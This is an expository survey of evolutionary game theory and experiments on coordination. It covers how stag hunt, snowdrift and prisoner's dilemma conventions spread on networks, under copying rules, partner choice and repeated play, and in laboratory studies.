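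On a ring, a single mutation to stag establishes the stag convention two times out of three, whatever the size of the ring. If 100 people all met each other instead, 40 would have to switch to stag at once. Undoing the convention on a ring of 100 people is much harder than establishing it, because any two adjacent stag hunters can rebuild it. At least 50 people, in alternate places, would have to switch to hare at once.

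Stag hunting does not spread faster on a ring as it becomes more common, because only the two hare hunters next to a cluster of stag hunters have a reason to switch, however large the cluster grows. If everyone reconsiders in each period, the cluster gains two people per period and grows from 2 to 100 in 49 periods. In a well-mixed population, growth speeds up once the convention is established because each convert makes stag more attractive to everybody, whereas on a ring each convert affects only two people.

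In the main stag hunt, with R = 4, the same process favours hare. A stag hunter with one hare-hunting neighbour earns 2 but would earn 2.5 by hunting hare, so a single hare hunter can turn an all-stag ring to hare. Playing with neighbours therefore speeds up the spread of the risk-dominant convention, whether or not it is the better one. *Fuzzy Conventions* (2021) cites a proof by Stephen Morris that a risk-dominated action cannot spread by this kind of contagion, and a later result that the risk-dominant convention is stochastically stable on any network.

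Weidenholzer's survey *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (2010) gives the general rule for a ring on which each person has k neighbours on either side. The expected wait for the risk-dominant convention depends on k and the mutation rate but not on population size.

Contagion also weakens Bergin and Lipman's objection that unequal mutation rates can make either convention last. In a well-mixed group of ten playing the main stag hunt, stag lasts if stag hunters mutate at the rate ε³ and hare hunters at the rate ε. On a ring of ten, one stag hunter's mutation is enough to establish hare, while five hare hunters must mutate to establish stag. For stag to last, the exponent on the stag hunters' mutation rate would have to exceed 5, or 50 on a ring of 100.

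### Copying the best-paid neighbour

The results change if people copy others instead of working out their own best action. Suppose everyone on the ring plays the main stag hunt with two neighbours on each side, then copies whoever earned the most in that group of five. If four stag hunters in a row are surrounded by hare hunters, the middle two each have three stag-hunting neighbours and earn a total of 12, while the hare hunters next to the row earn 10. Each of these hare hunters has one of the middle two as a neighbour, so they switch to stag. The row grows by two people per period, even though hare is risk-dominant.

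When each person has only two neighbours, a row of three stag hunters survives but does not grow. The middle one earns 8, but the nearest hare hunters, who earn 5, can see only the stag hunter at the end of the row, who earns 4. They would switch if they could see one person further. Weidenholzer reports that both results hold more generally. In any coordination game, the payoff-dominant convention lasts under this copying rule if the neighbourhoods and the population are large enough. It also lasts with small neighbourhoods if people can see slightly beyond those they play with.

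Copying the top earner can favour stag even when players have no fixed neighbours. Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo studied a population that pairs off at random in every round. Once two stag hunters meet, they earn 4 each, more than any hare hunter can. Everyone who then reconsiders copies them, ignoring the stag hunters who met a hare hunter and caught nothing. Two mutations can therefore be enough to move the population from hare to stag.

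### The three games on the same networks

Roca and colleagues ran the stag hunt, the snowdrift game and the prisoner's dilemma on the same networks, with the same rules for changing action. Each population had 10,000 members, each run lasted 10,000 steps, and each result is an average of 100 runs. In most runs, half the population, chosen at random, started by cooperating. The copying rules had no mutation, so an action that died out could not return.

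On a square grid where everyone has eight neighbours, copying in proportion to the payoff difference helped stag hunting spread. In one run the threshold was 65% stag hunters, so a well-mixed population starting at 50% would have ended up all hunting hare. On the grid, scattered stag hunters disappeared, but those who started near each other formed clusters that grew to fill the grid. The outcome depended on the share of stag hunters among the neighbours of people at the edge of a cluster, rather than on the share in the whole population.

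The payoffs of the main stag hunt show how this can happen. At a straight border between the two groups, a stag hunter has five stag-hunting neighbours and three hare-hunting ones, and a hare hunter has the reverse. The stag hunter earns 5 × 4 = 20, and the hare hunter earns 3 × 3 + 5 × 2 = 19. If people copy the neighbour with the highest payoff, the border moves outward, and just six stag hunters in a two-by-three block can take over the whole grid. In a well-mixed population of 10,000, about 6,667 people would have to hunt stag for it to take over.

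The effect requires a network with triangles, in which a person's neighbours are also each other's neighbours. A grid where everyone has only four neighbours has no triangles, and it gave results much like those on a random network. Networks with triangles and a few random long-distance links gave almost the same results as the grid but usually settled faster.

#### Why a grid can reduce cooperation in the snowdrift game

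In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May showed that placing players on a grid can keep cooperators alive in a prisoner's dilemma. Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli found in 2004 that a grid reduced cooperation in the snowdrift game for most of the payoffs they tried. Researchers had expected it to help even more in that game, where some people cooperate even without a grid. Hauert and Doebeli thought the payoffs of the snowdrift game prevent cooperators from forming compact clusters.

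The games Roca and colleagues studied include the snowdrift game in the payoff table, with its payoffs divided by 3. In the table's payoffs, a defector surrounded by eight cooperators earns 8 × 5 = 40, while each neighbouring cooperator earns 7 × 3 + 1 = 22, so the neighbours tend to copy the defector. Roca and colleagues explain the result by the kind of equilibrium each game has. A grid preserves areas where the local share of cooperators is high. In a stag hunt, a high local share turns nearby hare hunters into stag hunters, but in a snowdrift game, a local share above the equilibrium turns cooperators into defectors.

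But part of the contrast with the prisoner's dilemma came from the copying rules. Nowak and May's players copied the neighbour with the highest payoff, while Hauert and Doebeli's copied a neighbour with probability proportional to the payoff difference. When Roca and colleagues used the same rule for both games, the grid had similar effects on them. It increased cooperation when the temptation to defect, T, was small and, in the snowdrift game, reduced it when T was large. With R = 1 and P = 0, the effect in the snowdrift game switched from positive to negative at about T = 1.15 under proportional copying and about T = 1.7 under copying the best neighbour. The game in the payoff table has T = 5/3 on this scale, so a grid reduces cooperation under proportional copying and slightly increases it under copying the best neighbour.

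#### Well-connected people

Francisco Santos and co-workers studied networks where a few people, called hubs, have far more neighbours than the rest. Hubs raised cooperation strongly in the snowdrift game and had little effect in the other two games. With the snowdrift payoffs from the table, a defecting hub with 50 neighbours, half of whom cooperate, earns 125 at first. Its success leads its neighbours to defect too, and its payoff falls towards zero. A cooperating hub with the same neighbours earns 100 at first, and its payoff rises towards 150 as they copy it.

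In the snowdrift game, a cooperating hub earns something from every neighbour, even those that defect. In the main stag hunt, a hub that hunts stag earns nothing if all its neighbours hunt hare, so it has no early advantage.

| Network and rule | Stag hunt | Snowdrift game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, eight neighbours, copying in proportion to the payoff difference | More stag | Less cooperation, unless temptation is small | Almost no change |
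| Same grid, copying the best-paid neighbour | More stag | More cooperation, unless temptation is large | More cooperation for some payoffs |
| Network with hubs, proportional copying | Little change | Much more cooperation | Little change |
| Network with hubs, copying the best-paid neighbour | Less stag | More cooperation | Most cooperation when neighbour counts vary moderately |
| Same networks, best response | Little change, except on grids | Little change | Little change |

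The exception in the last row is that a grid helps stag when less than half the population starts by playing it and hurts stag when more than half does.

#### When payoffs matter only slightly

With weak selection, there is a formula for random networks on which everybody has the same number of neighbours, k. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Martin Nowak showed that such a population behaves like a well-mixed one playing a slightly different game. With payoffs scaled so that R = 1 and P = 0, the network adds an amount Δ to S and subtracts it from T. The size and sign of Δ depend on the payoffs, on k and on how people change their action. If a randomly chosen person leaves and the neighbours compete to fill the place, for instance,

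Δ = (k + S − T + 1) / ((k + 1)(k − 2))

The table applies the formulas for three rules to the payoffs used here, with four neighbours each.

| How actions change | Threshold in the main stag hunt | Cooperators in the snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed population | 67% | 33% |
| Each person compares with one random neighbour | 83% | 17% |
| Neighbours compete to fill an empty place | 43% | 70% |
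| Each person chooses between their own and their neighbours' actions by payoff | 55% | 55% |

Under weak selection, the network pushes the stag hunt and the snowdrift game in the same direction, towards cooperation or away from it, depending on the rule. The prisoner's dilemma remains a prisoner's dilemma under all three rules and ends in full defection. But under strong selection, Roca and colleagues usually found that the network affected the stag hunt and the snowdrift game differently. They concluded that results from one model should not be extended to other games, networks or rules without checking. Finding out which copying rule people use requires observing them, because a simulation only shows what follows from a given rule.

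### Relatives as neighbours

Neighbouring animals are often relatives, because the young do not move far. Van Cleve and Lehmann (2013) worked out how this affects the stag hunt in *Stochastic stability and the evolution of coordination in spatially structured populations*. In their model, animals live in groups and inherit a probability of hunting stag, which changes by small mutations. A single number between −1 and 1, κ, describes the effect of the group structure. It is higher when group members are more closely related and lower when relatives compete harder for the same places.

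In the main stag hunt, their formula gives (2 − κ)/(3(1 + κ)) as the probability above which selection favours more stag hunting, where κ is relatedness. This threshold is the usual two-thirds without relatedness, one half at κ = 0.2 and one third at κ = 0.5. It falls because relatedness makes an animal with a gene for hunting stag more likely to have companions with the same gene.

If fitness is 1 plus the payoff, stag can last in the long run in a very large population only if κ is above about 0.27. Suppose there are many groups, one animal dies at a time, payoffs affect the number of young and 10% of the young move to another group. Then κ is 0.31 in groups of two but only 0.23 in groups of three, so in the main game stag would last only in pairs.

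Crowding can reverse the effect. If every animal breeds once and each group shrinks back to N members before any of the young leave, κ is −1/(N − 1), or about −0.11 in groups of ten. In the game with R = 6, stag lasts when κ is zero, but hare replaces it when κ is below about −0.04.

### Choosing whom to hunt with

Stag hunters can also find each other by choice. Suppose a fraction r of each person's meetings are with people who act the same way, and the rest are random. In the main game, a stag hunter then does better than a hare hunter if the share of stag hunters is above (2 − 4r)/(3(1 − r)). With r = 0.25, this threshold falls from 67% to 44%. With r = 0.5, it falls to zero, so even a few stag hunters can spread their convention.

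In *A Dynamic Model of Social Network Formation* (2000), Brian Skyrms and Robin Pemantle showed how such meetings could come about without anybody planning them. Each person starts by visiting others at random, and a visit with a high payoff makes another visit to the same person more likely. Suppose there are four stag hunters and six hare hunters, and each person starts with a weight of 1 on each of the other nine. A stag hunter's chance of visiting another stag hunter is 3 in 9. One successful visit adds the payoff of 4 to the weight on the person visited, which raises the chance to 7 in 13. A visit to a hare hunter adds nothing. Over time, the stag hunters visit almost only each other.

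Skyrms and Pemantle then let people sometimes copy a more successful action. If people were quick to change what they hunted, hare usually won, because stag hunters gave up before finding each other. If they were slow to change, stag usually won. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* (Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, 2006) found a similar effect of timing in networks, where cooperators did well if people could replace unwelcome partners quickly enough.

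Moving away can have the same effect as choosing partners. In Jeffrey Ely's *Local Conventions*, players choose their neighbourhood as well as their strategy, and only efficient strategies survive in the long run. A hare hunter who appears among stag hunters no longer converts them, because they can leave. Weidenholzer describes a model by Ahmed Anwar in which not everyone can move and some people get stuck where others hunt hare, so the two conventions can coexist.

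But freedom to choose partners does not always help. Sanjeev Goyal and Vega-Redondo modelled people who pay a cost for each link to another person and add up the payoffs from all their links. When links cost little, everybody links to everybody and the risk-dominant convention lasts. With the payoffs of the main stag hunt, stag lasts once a link costs more than 1. Suppose the cost is 1.5 and half the population hunts stag. Stag hunters link only to each other, gaining 2.5 from each link after paying for it. Hare hunters link to everyone, gaining 1.5 from each stag hunter and 0.5 from each hare hunter. The hare hunters have twice as many links but earn less in total.

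Long-lasting partnerships can also help stag hunting. In Bilancini and Boncinelli's model, a player who hunts stag by mistake can lead a partner who expects to stay to switch to stag.

### Hunts that need a minimum number of people

Many joint projects need several people, though not everyone. Suppose that groups of n people form at random, that a hunt succeeds if at least M members take part, and that everyone in the group then receives b, including those who stayed at home. Taking part costs c. A person's participation changes the result only if exactly M − 1 of the others take part, so joining pays when

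C(n − 1, M − 1) x^(M − 1) (1 − x)^(n − M) > c/b

where x is the share of the population that takes part and C(n − 1, M − 1) is the number of ways to choose M − 1 people from the other n − 1.

In groups of five with c/b = 0.2, the result depends on M:

| Hunters needed out of five | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A stable mixture with 33% taking part, as in a snowdrift game |
| 3 | Below 24%, participation collapses. Above it, participation moves to 76% |
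| 5 | Below 67%, participation collapses. Above it, everyone takes part, as in a stag hunt |

When a hunt needs three of five people to succeed, the game combines the other two. Participation must start above a threshold to last, and even then it stops short of everyone, because people in a group that already has enough hunters would rather stay at home. If the cost is more than 37.5% of the benefit, nobody takes part in the long run, whatever the starting share. Jorge Pacheco and colleagues described the same combination in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas* (2009), for hunts in which the catch also grows with the number of hunters.

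Larger groups make participation less common. If three hunters are still enough but the group has ten members, the stable share falls from 76% to 36%. *Threshold Games and Cooperation on Multiplayer Graphs* reports the same effect in simulations on networks, however many hunters are needed. In these simulations, network structure mostly reduced cooperation because it made the stable mixture more likely to collapse into full defection.

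Van Cleve and Lehmann found that strong competition among relatives can remove the conventions in larger groups. The animals in their model then settle on a mixture of the two actions, as they would in a snowdrift game.

### How many games people play before they change

Most models assume that everyone plays many games before anyone changes action. In *The importance of selection rate in the evolution of cooperation*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2005) dropped this assumption. Random pairs play s games, and then one birth occurs as in the Moran process, with the payoffs from those games as fitness. All payoffs then return to zero.

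If s is 1, only two individuals have a payoff when selection acts. If both hunt stag, a stag hunter reproduces however much the stag is worth. Payoffs matter only when a stag hunter meets a hare hunter, and then the hare hunter is always more likely to reproduce. In the main game, where a lone stag hunter earns nothing, the hare hunter is certain to reproduce. When a share x of the population hunts stag, the odds that this share falls rather than rises are (1 + x) to x, so a fall is about twice as likely as a rise even when 90% hunt stag.

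Their own example had R = 6, S = 1, T = 5 and P = 2, with 100 individuals and a threshold of one half. When s was about 100 or more, a population that started with half its members hunting stag was about equally likely to end at either convention. When s was 1, the population nearly always ended with everyone hunting hare, unless almost everyone hunted stag at the start.

Fast selection also turned the snowdrift game's mix of cooperators and defectors into full defection, and it made defection even more likely in the prisoner's dilemma. Defectors could win even in the harmony game, where cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does. In the later review, Roca and colleagues found that the harmony game returned to its usual result once s reached about 10, and the stag hunt once s reached about 100. The pattern was the same when everyone had some fitness that did not depend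 on the game.

### Repeated games and memory

In a repeated game, people can respond to what a partner did before. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) simulates populations whose members repeatedly play the stag hunt, the snowdrift game, the prisoner's dilemma and the harmony game with the same partner. The simulations fix R at 1 and P at 0 and vary S and T, which gives 289 games.

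A strategy with a memory of one round consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible result of the previous round. Tit-for-tat is one such strategy. A strategy with a memory of two rounds has sixteen probabilities. Players almost never act with complete certainty, so they occasionally make mistakes.

In each generation, everyone first plays a long repeated game with a random partner and receives the average payoff per round. Then, with a small probability μ, each player adopts a random new strategy. Otherwise, the player looks at a random role model and is more likely to copy their strategy the better the role model did. The main runs lasted a million generations.

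With 100 players and a mutation rate of 0.01%, many stag hunts reached the maximum payoff, but many prisoner's dilemmas stayed far below it. With 1,000 players, a mutation rate of 1% and one round of memory, all the prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and harmony games reached the maximum, but most snowdrift games fell short. With two rounds of memory, all 289 games reached the maximum.

#### Taking turns in the snowdrift game

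In many of these snowdrift games, players earn the most by taking turns cooperating. With S = 2 and T = 3, for example, two players average 2.5 each per round if one cooperates while the other defects, but only 1 each if both cooperate. They can share the higher payoff fairly in two ways. "Swap" players change roles after every round, while "hold" players keep their roles for a long time before changing.

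When players remember one round, evolution tends to reach holding first, because holding does better against random strategies. But the fair version of holding is not stable. In the example, players who never volunteer to cooperate do better against fair holders, take over, and lower everyone's payoff. Swapping would be stable and efficient, but it cannot invade once these players are common. Nowak calls this the "Hold-trap", and populations that began with swap strategies avoided it.

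The trap appeared only in games where S > R, meaning that a player gets a higher payoff from cooperating alone than from cooperating together. Nowak counts these as snowdrift games, but the definition used here requires R > S. Under this definition, one round of memory was enough.

#### Why large populations and frequent mutation help

Nowak examined the effect of population size in a simple prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator gives up c so that the other player gains b. When c is 95% of b, the population switches between periods of cooperation and periods of defection. More mutation shortens the periods of defection because it produces more strategies like tit-for-tat, which can invade when several of them appear together.

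Periods of cooperation end when players gradually become so forgiving that defectors can exploit them. In a population of 100, more mutation shortens these periods. In a population of 500 or 1,000, more mutation sustains or lengthens them, up to a point, because a variety of strategies slows the drift towards unconditional cooperation. With 1,000 players and strong selection, the population cooperated nearly all the time at mutation rates between 0.5% and 5%. At rates below 0.01% it mostly defected, and at rates above 5% mutation overwhelmed selection. Cooperation was high even when c was 99.7% of b.

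Earlier models often assumed small populations or extremely rare mutation, which may explain why they found cooperation only when cooperators gave up little. The result depends on which new strategies players try. In the main runs, a third of the probabilities in new strategies were almost 0, a third were almost 1 and the rest were anywhere in between. When all values were equally likely, few games reached the maximum payoff.

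### When a safe option comes with a chance to free-ride

In a stag hunt, someone who hunts hare takes a safe option and does not free-ride on the stag hunters. In many real problems, people can choose either to play safe or to free-ride. Takesue (2025) gives the example of climate change, where someone can help to limit it, leave that to others, or move to a less exposed place. *Hinderance of cooperation by individual solutions* models this choice with three actions: cooperating, defecting, and an "individual solution" that gives the same payoff whatever others do. Cooperating and the individual solution alone form a stag hunt, while cooperating and defecting alone form a prisoner's dilemma.

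In a well-mixed population, only the individual solution, where people look after themselves, is stable. Defectors can always invade cooperators, but once cooperators are rare, defectors earn less than people who look after themselves. A stag hunt convention that would be stable with two actions therefore fails when free-riding is added as a third.

Takesue then simulated 14,400 players on a grid with four neighbours each. When solving the problem was worth 1.9 and joint cooperation cost each player 1, at most 23% cooperated, and only when the individual solution had a moderate cost. When its cost was low, nearly everyone chose it. At higher costs the three actions replaced one another in a cycle, with defectors replacing cooperators, individual solvers replacing defectors, and cooperators replacing individual solvers.

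Some other payoffs led to full cooperation, but only without mutation. In one case, mutual cooperation paid 1, defecting against a cooperator 1.6, cooperating alone −0.16 and the individual solution 0.38. Every run without mutation ended in full cooperation, but with one mutation in 10,000 updates, the individual solution took over. For many payoffs, even a rate of one in a hundred million destroyed cooperation.

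A single defector among cooperators earns 6.4 from its four neighbours, while each of those neighbours earns 2.84, so defection spreads. A mutant's action is much less likely to spread in the main stag hunt. A lone hare hunter on a grid with eight neighbours earns 24 and the neighbouring stag hunters earn 28, so the hare hunter is more likely to copy them. Roca and colleagues left mutation and free-riding out of the simulations that favoured stag on grids, so those simulations cannot show whether clusters of stag hunters would last if people could also share the catch without hunting.

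## Laboratory stag hunts played by people

Whether stag or hare lasts as the convention in a model depends heavily on assumptions about how people learn and make mistakes. In a laboratory, researchers can set the payoffs and observe how people learn and what mistakes they make.

In the usual experiment, a dozen or more students sit at separate computers and cannot talk to each other. In each round, the computer pairs them at random and shows them the payoff table. Each student chooses one of two actions with neutral labels such as "1" and "2", then sees what the partner chose. After eight to two hundred rounds, the researchers typically pay each student for one or a few rounds picked at random.

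Experimenters change players' partners between rounds because someone with a fixed partner might hunt stag at a loss for a few rounds to persuade the other to join. That would turn the experiment into a study of repeated play. In the strictest designs, nobody meets the same person twice.

### Groups that settle on the lowest effort

In 1990 John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published an experiment on the minimum-effort game, which extends the stag hunt to larger groups and more than two actions. Each member of a group chooses an effort level. Everyone's payoff rises with the lowest effort in the group and falls with their own effort. Any effort level is a convention if everyone chooses it, and everyone does best if all choose the highest.

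Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020) recount in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* that people in such experiments tended to settle quickly on the lowest effort. Lim and Neary (2016) write in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics* that this happened consistently once the group exceeded a certain size.

A version with two effort levels shows why group size matters. Each person chooses an effort of 1 or 2 and earns the group's lowest effort minus half their own. Low effort earns 0.5 for certain. High effort earns 1 if everyone else also chooses it, and nothing otherwise. In a pair, high effort is worthwhile if the other person is more than 50% likely to choose it. In a group of fifteen, it is worthwhile if each of the other fourteen is more than 95% likely to choose it.

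### The same threshold with different stakes

In 2001 Battalio, Larry Samuelson and Van Huyck compared three stag hunts that all had a threshold of 80%. With a lone stag hunter's payoff set at 0 and the payoff for hunting stag together at 45, the payoff advantages g(x) were 50x − 40, 25x − 20 and 15x − 12. They called the slope of g the optimization premium, because it measures how much people lose by choosing the worse action. Under the replicator equation, a population playing the first game changes more than three times as fast as one playing the third.

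*Coordination in stag hunt games* (Silva, 2024) reports an experiment with three games. In each game, eight groups of eight people played 75 rounds. Across the three games, the share choosing stag fell from 63% in the first round to 24% in the last. A larger premium sped up learning and made groups more likely to settle on hare.

### Eight experiments pooled, and a new one

Dal Bó and colleagues obtained the original data from eight earlier stag hunt experiments, with 970 people in 90 sessions. In all eight, participants changed partners and could not communicate before choosing. To compare games with different payoffs, they used the size of stag's basin of attraction, which is the highest probability of meeting a hare hunter at which hunting stag is still worthwhile. It equals 1 − x*, so it is 1/3 in the main stag hunt, 3/5 with R = 6 and 5/7 with R = 8.

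People chose stag more often in games where it had a larger basin of attraction, and this relationship was stronger in round 8 than in round 1. In the two games where stag was risk-dominant, most people chose it by round 8. But when hare was risk-dominant, the share choosing stag in round 8 ranged from 0% to 100% across sessions.

Some of this variation probably came from the experimental designs. Among games with a basin of 1/5, stag was more common in experiments where the same two people could expect to meet more often. The data also covered a narrow range of basins, with 72% of the games between 1/5 and 1/3.

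Dal Bó and colleagues therefore ran a new experiment with a wider range of payoffs. Two stag hunters always got 90 each and two hare hunters 60 each, while S and T varied across sixteen games. Seventy students played all sixteen games at once in each of 15 rounds and never met the same partner twice. The table shows the share of students choosing stag in the last round, with the threshold x* in brackets.

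| | S = 40 | S = 30 | S = 20 | S = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 25 | 97% (24%) | 96% (32%) | 91% (38%) | 57% (43%) |
| T = 45 | 96% (31%) | 80% (40%) | 40% (47%) | 19% (53%) |
| T = 65 | 84% (44%) | 36% (55%) | 20% (62%) | 10% (67%) |
| T = 85 | 50% (80%) | 21% (86%) | 11% (89%) | 9% (91%) |

In the game with T = 65 and S = 10, the threshold is two-thirds, as in the main stag hunt, and the share choosing stag fell from 44% in the first round to 10% in the last. In the game with T = 45 and S = 30, the threshold is 40%, as in the variant with R = 6, and the share rose from 74% to 80%.

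Selection predicts the direction of both changes, since the first group started below its threshold and the second above it. The same is true of 13 of the 16 games. In the other three, the share choosing stag started above the threshold but fell anyway. These results are averages over four sessions, which could differ greatly. In the game with T = 25 and S = 10, stag rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another.

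#### What risk dominance fails to predict

Stag is risk-dominant in the eight games whose threshold is below 50%. In most of them a large majority chose stag by the end, but with T = 45 and S = 20 only 40% did. More people, 50%, chose stag with T = 85 and S = 40, even though the threshold there is 80%. Overall, the size of the basin made little difference when hare was risk-dominant and a large difference when stag was.

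Attitudes to risk do not seem to explain these results. In another version, 70 new students played for points that were percentage chances of winning $35 instead of money. Someone who wants the best chance of winning should then value an even chance of 90 points or none at exactly 45 points, however much they dislike risk. These students behaved almost exactly like those who had played for money.

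Dal Bó and colleagues had other students play just one of the sixteen games, either the one with T = 45 and S = 30 or the one with T = 65 and S = 20. In both games, these students chose stag much more often than the students who played all sixteen at once. In the second game, stag became more common with experience, even though hare was risk-dominant.

The researchers suspected that sixteen games were simply harder to think about than one, so they made the single games harder by adding three more actions to each. This changed little. In the first round, however, people were more likely to choose stag in a game if the games next to it on the screen were favourable to stag. People may therefore carry expectations from one situation to a similar one, which no model based only on the payoffs of a single game would capture.

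### Does it matter how much better stag is?

The payoff advantage g(x) depends on R − T and P − S, but not directly on R − P, which is how much more everyone earns under the stag convention than under the hare convention. An experiment by Kendall, which Silva describes, compared two games that differ in this respect. If we subtract a constant so that a lone stag hunter gets 0, the payoffs are:

| | R | S | T | P | Payoff advantage g(x) | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 75 |
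|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 14 | 0 | 3 | 13 | 24x − 13 | 64% | 50% |
| Game 2 | 84 | 0 | 73 | 13 | 24x − 13 | 81% | 88% |

Since g(x) is the same in both games, the replicator equation, best response and logit learning all predict the same change from the same starting share. But people were more likely to choose stag from the start in Game 2, where moving from the hare convention to the stag convention raises each player's payoff by 71, compared with 1 in Game 1. This difference in behavior widened as they played. Each game had only four sessions, and those of Game 1 ranged from one where everyone hunted stag by the end to one where almost everyone hunted hare.

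Silva pooled ten experiments with 33 games, and hare was risk-dominant or nearly so in every game. The average share choosing stag fell from 61% in the first round to 37% in the last, but in 18% of sessions at least 80% of people still chose stag in the last round. Silva reports more than 2,500 players but apparently counts some people several times, because the total includes 1,140 from the experiment by Dal Bó and colleagues, where most students played many games at once.

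To explain the variation, Silva proposed a measure called relative salience, which compares the attraction of stag's payoff with that of hare's safety. Let p be (P − S)/(R − S) and q be (R − T)/(R − S). Relative salience is then

[e/(e + e^p)] / [e^p/(e^p + e^q)]

On average, a majority kept choosing stag only when this number was above about 1.15, and most people soon chose hare when it was below 1. It is 1.44 with R = 6 and 1.67 with R = 8, but 1.11 in the main stag hunt, which is between the two thresholds, so it gives no clear prediction for that game. In Silva's analysis, it predicted choices better than risk dominance or the optimization premium did, especially in later rounds. But Silva used existing data, including the two games that motivated the idea, so new experiments would be a stronger test.

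Jagau (2024), in *To Catch a Stag*, designed an experiment to separate the two influences. People made one-off choices in many games without learning the results, so they could not adapt to each other. They also stated what they expected others to do. Payoff dominance and risk dominance each affected choices independently. Differences in what people expected of others explained their reactions to risk dominance and most of their reactions to payoff dominance. Kendall's result therefore probably arose because people expected others to try for a stag that was worth much more, and so tried for it themselves.

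### Payoffs that change every round

In 2000 Frederick Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio published an experiment in which people coordinated on stag unusually often. The researchers changed the payoffs a little in every round instead of repeating the same game.

This was surprising because the theory of global games, which covers games with changing payoffs, predicts the opposite. In these games, each player receives a private, slightly inaccurate signal of the payoffs, and so cannot be sure what the others have seen. Suppose S = 0, T = 3 and P = 2, as in the main stag hunt, and R varies. Hunting stag together is an equilibrium whenever R is above 3, but the theory predicts that people will hunt stag only when their signal of R is above about 5, where stag becomes risk-dominant.

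In *When less information is good enough*, Van Huyck, Viriyavipart and Brown (2018) compared a version of the game that gave everyone the same public signal, as in the earlier experiment, with one that gave each person a private signal, as the theory requires. Play approached the payoff-dominant action in both versions, so private signals did not produce the risk-dominant result that the theory predicts.

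After reviewing other experiments, Van Huyck and colleagues suggested that this success may have been due more to peculiarities of their set-up than to any general tendency towards payoff dominance. Perhaps people who face a slightly different game each time cannot form a habit for any one game, so they adopt a general rule, such as choosing the action that would be best for everyone. But variety alone is not enough, because the students who played sixteen games at once chose stag less often than those who played one.

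Players may also receive slightly different signals if they misjudge the payoffs, even when the experimenter doesn't create those differences. In an experiment reported in *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, such misjudgments accounted for roughly half of the unexplained variation in people's choices.

### How often people make mistakes

Models of mutation differ on whether mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer. To measure mistakes, researchers first have to know what people are trying to do. Mäs and Helbing (2020), in *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*, therefore limited what participants knew. Participants saw their neighbours' choices from the previous round but not what those neighbours had earned, so they could not copy successful people. About all they could do was choose the best reply to their neighbours' previous choices.

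In the main experiment, 20 people sat in a ring, each linked to the two nearest people on each side, and chose red or blue for 150 rounds. They earned 1 for each neighbour who chose the same colour, plus a bonus for choosing their favourite colour, which alternated around the ring. The game had conventions, but it was not a stag hunt because neither colour was better for everyone.

If people never deviated from the best reply, most would keep choosing their favourite colour forever. But when the bonus was 1, two deviations could start a chain reaction. Suppose two blue-lovers on either side of a red-lover choose red by mistake. The next blue-lover then has three red neighbours and one blue neighbour. Choosing red earns 3 and blue only 2, so that person switches too, and red spreads around the ring. With a bonus of 3, blue would still earn more and the mistakes would die out.

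All three groups with a bonus of 1 settled on a single colour, while the three with a bonus of 3 stayed mixed. The theory that people always choose a best reply was right about 96% of individual choices but wrong about the outcome with the smaller bonus.

*A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games* (Mäs and Nax, 2016) analysed what appear to be the same data and found that people deviated less often when deviating lost them more payoff. Mäs and Helbing fitted the logit rule to the choices and estimated β at 1.5. At this value, a person who would lose 1 by deviating does so 18% of the time, while a person who would lose 3 does so about 1% of the time. This supports the assumption that mistakes are rarer when they lose a person more payoff, an assumption that favours hare in the main stag hunt.

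Lim and Neary got a different result. In their experiment, 240 students in twelve groups of 20 played 200 rounds of a game in which each player played everyone else in the group. Each group had two factions that preferred different conventions. About 7.6% of choices were not best replies to the previous round, and this share fell over time. How often players deviated from the best reply depended on what it would earn, but not on what the deviation would earn.

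Lim and Neary considered their test of the effect of costs more thorough because payoffs in their game took 80 different values, while half the treatments that Mäs and Nax analysed had only six. Their result is closer in form to Bilancini and Boncinelli's assumption that the chance of a mistake depends on how well a person is doing than to the logit rule.

Many deviations also seem to have been deliberate. In one version of the game, when the action that one faction preferred was the best reply for everyone, members of that faction deviated 2% of the time and members of the other faction 21% of the time. Some people wrote afterwards that they had deviated to show they were unhappy with the current convention. People who deviated in one round did so again in the next about half the time, compared with 3% to 4% of the time for people who had not deviated.

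The mutation counts in theoretical models assume that each person's mistakes are independent of the last round and of other people's mistakes. If two people in a group of ten persistently hunt hare in the main game, only one more has to join them to end the stag convention. Deliberate deviation could also help establish a stag convention, if people unhappy with a hare convention keep hunting stag.

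The students' conventions changed often, with the group moving from the region favouring one outcome to the region favouring another between 5 and 27 times in each session. They could change because some conventions were easy to leave. In one version, if each faction was following its own preference, three deviations among the 20 people were enough to change somebody's best reply.

### Groups of neighbours

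In simulations by Roca and colleagues, stag spread more easily on clustered networks, where a person's neighbours are also each other's neighbours. Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues tested this with people in *Coordination on Networks* (2013). Participants reached the efficient outcome no more often on a highly clustered network than on a random one, although the researchers' simulations had predicted a difference. The participants were not simply choosing the best reply to the previous round. When the researchers simulated the rule people had actually used, the results matched those from the laboratory.

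Mäs and Helbing's finding that 96% of choices were best replies seems to conflict with this, but they deliberately gave people little other information. Their figure therefore shows how reliably people can follow the best-reply rule, not that they would choose it if they knew more.

Experienced players may not need a helpful network to reach the better convention. *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games* reports that they coordinated on the payoff-dominant convention even though the other one was risk-dominant. Inexperienced players reached a convention by adapting to each other, and the network's shape did not affect their chance of reaching the better one. Players' responses to deviations from a convention also cast doubt on the idea that mistakes favour the risk-dominant action.

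### The snowdrift game and the prisoner's dilemma

Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, tested the snowdrift game in its hawk-dove form. Two hawks got 0 each, two doves got 9 each, and when a hawk met a dove, the hawk got 15 and the dove got 3. These payoffs are three times the snowdrift payoffs used throughout this text, with doves as cooperators, so selection should lead to one-third doves and two-thirds hawks.

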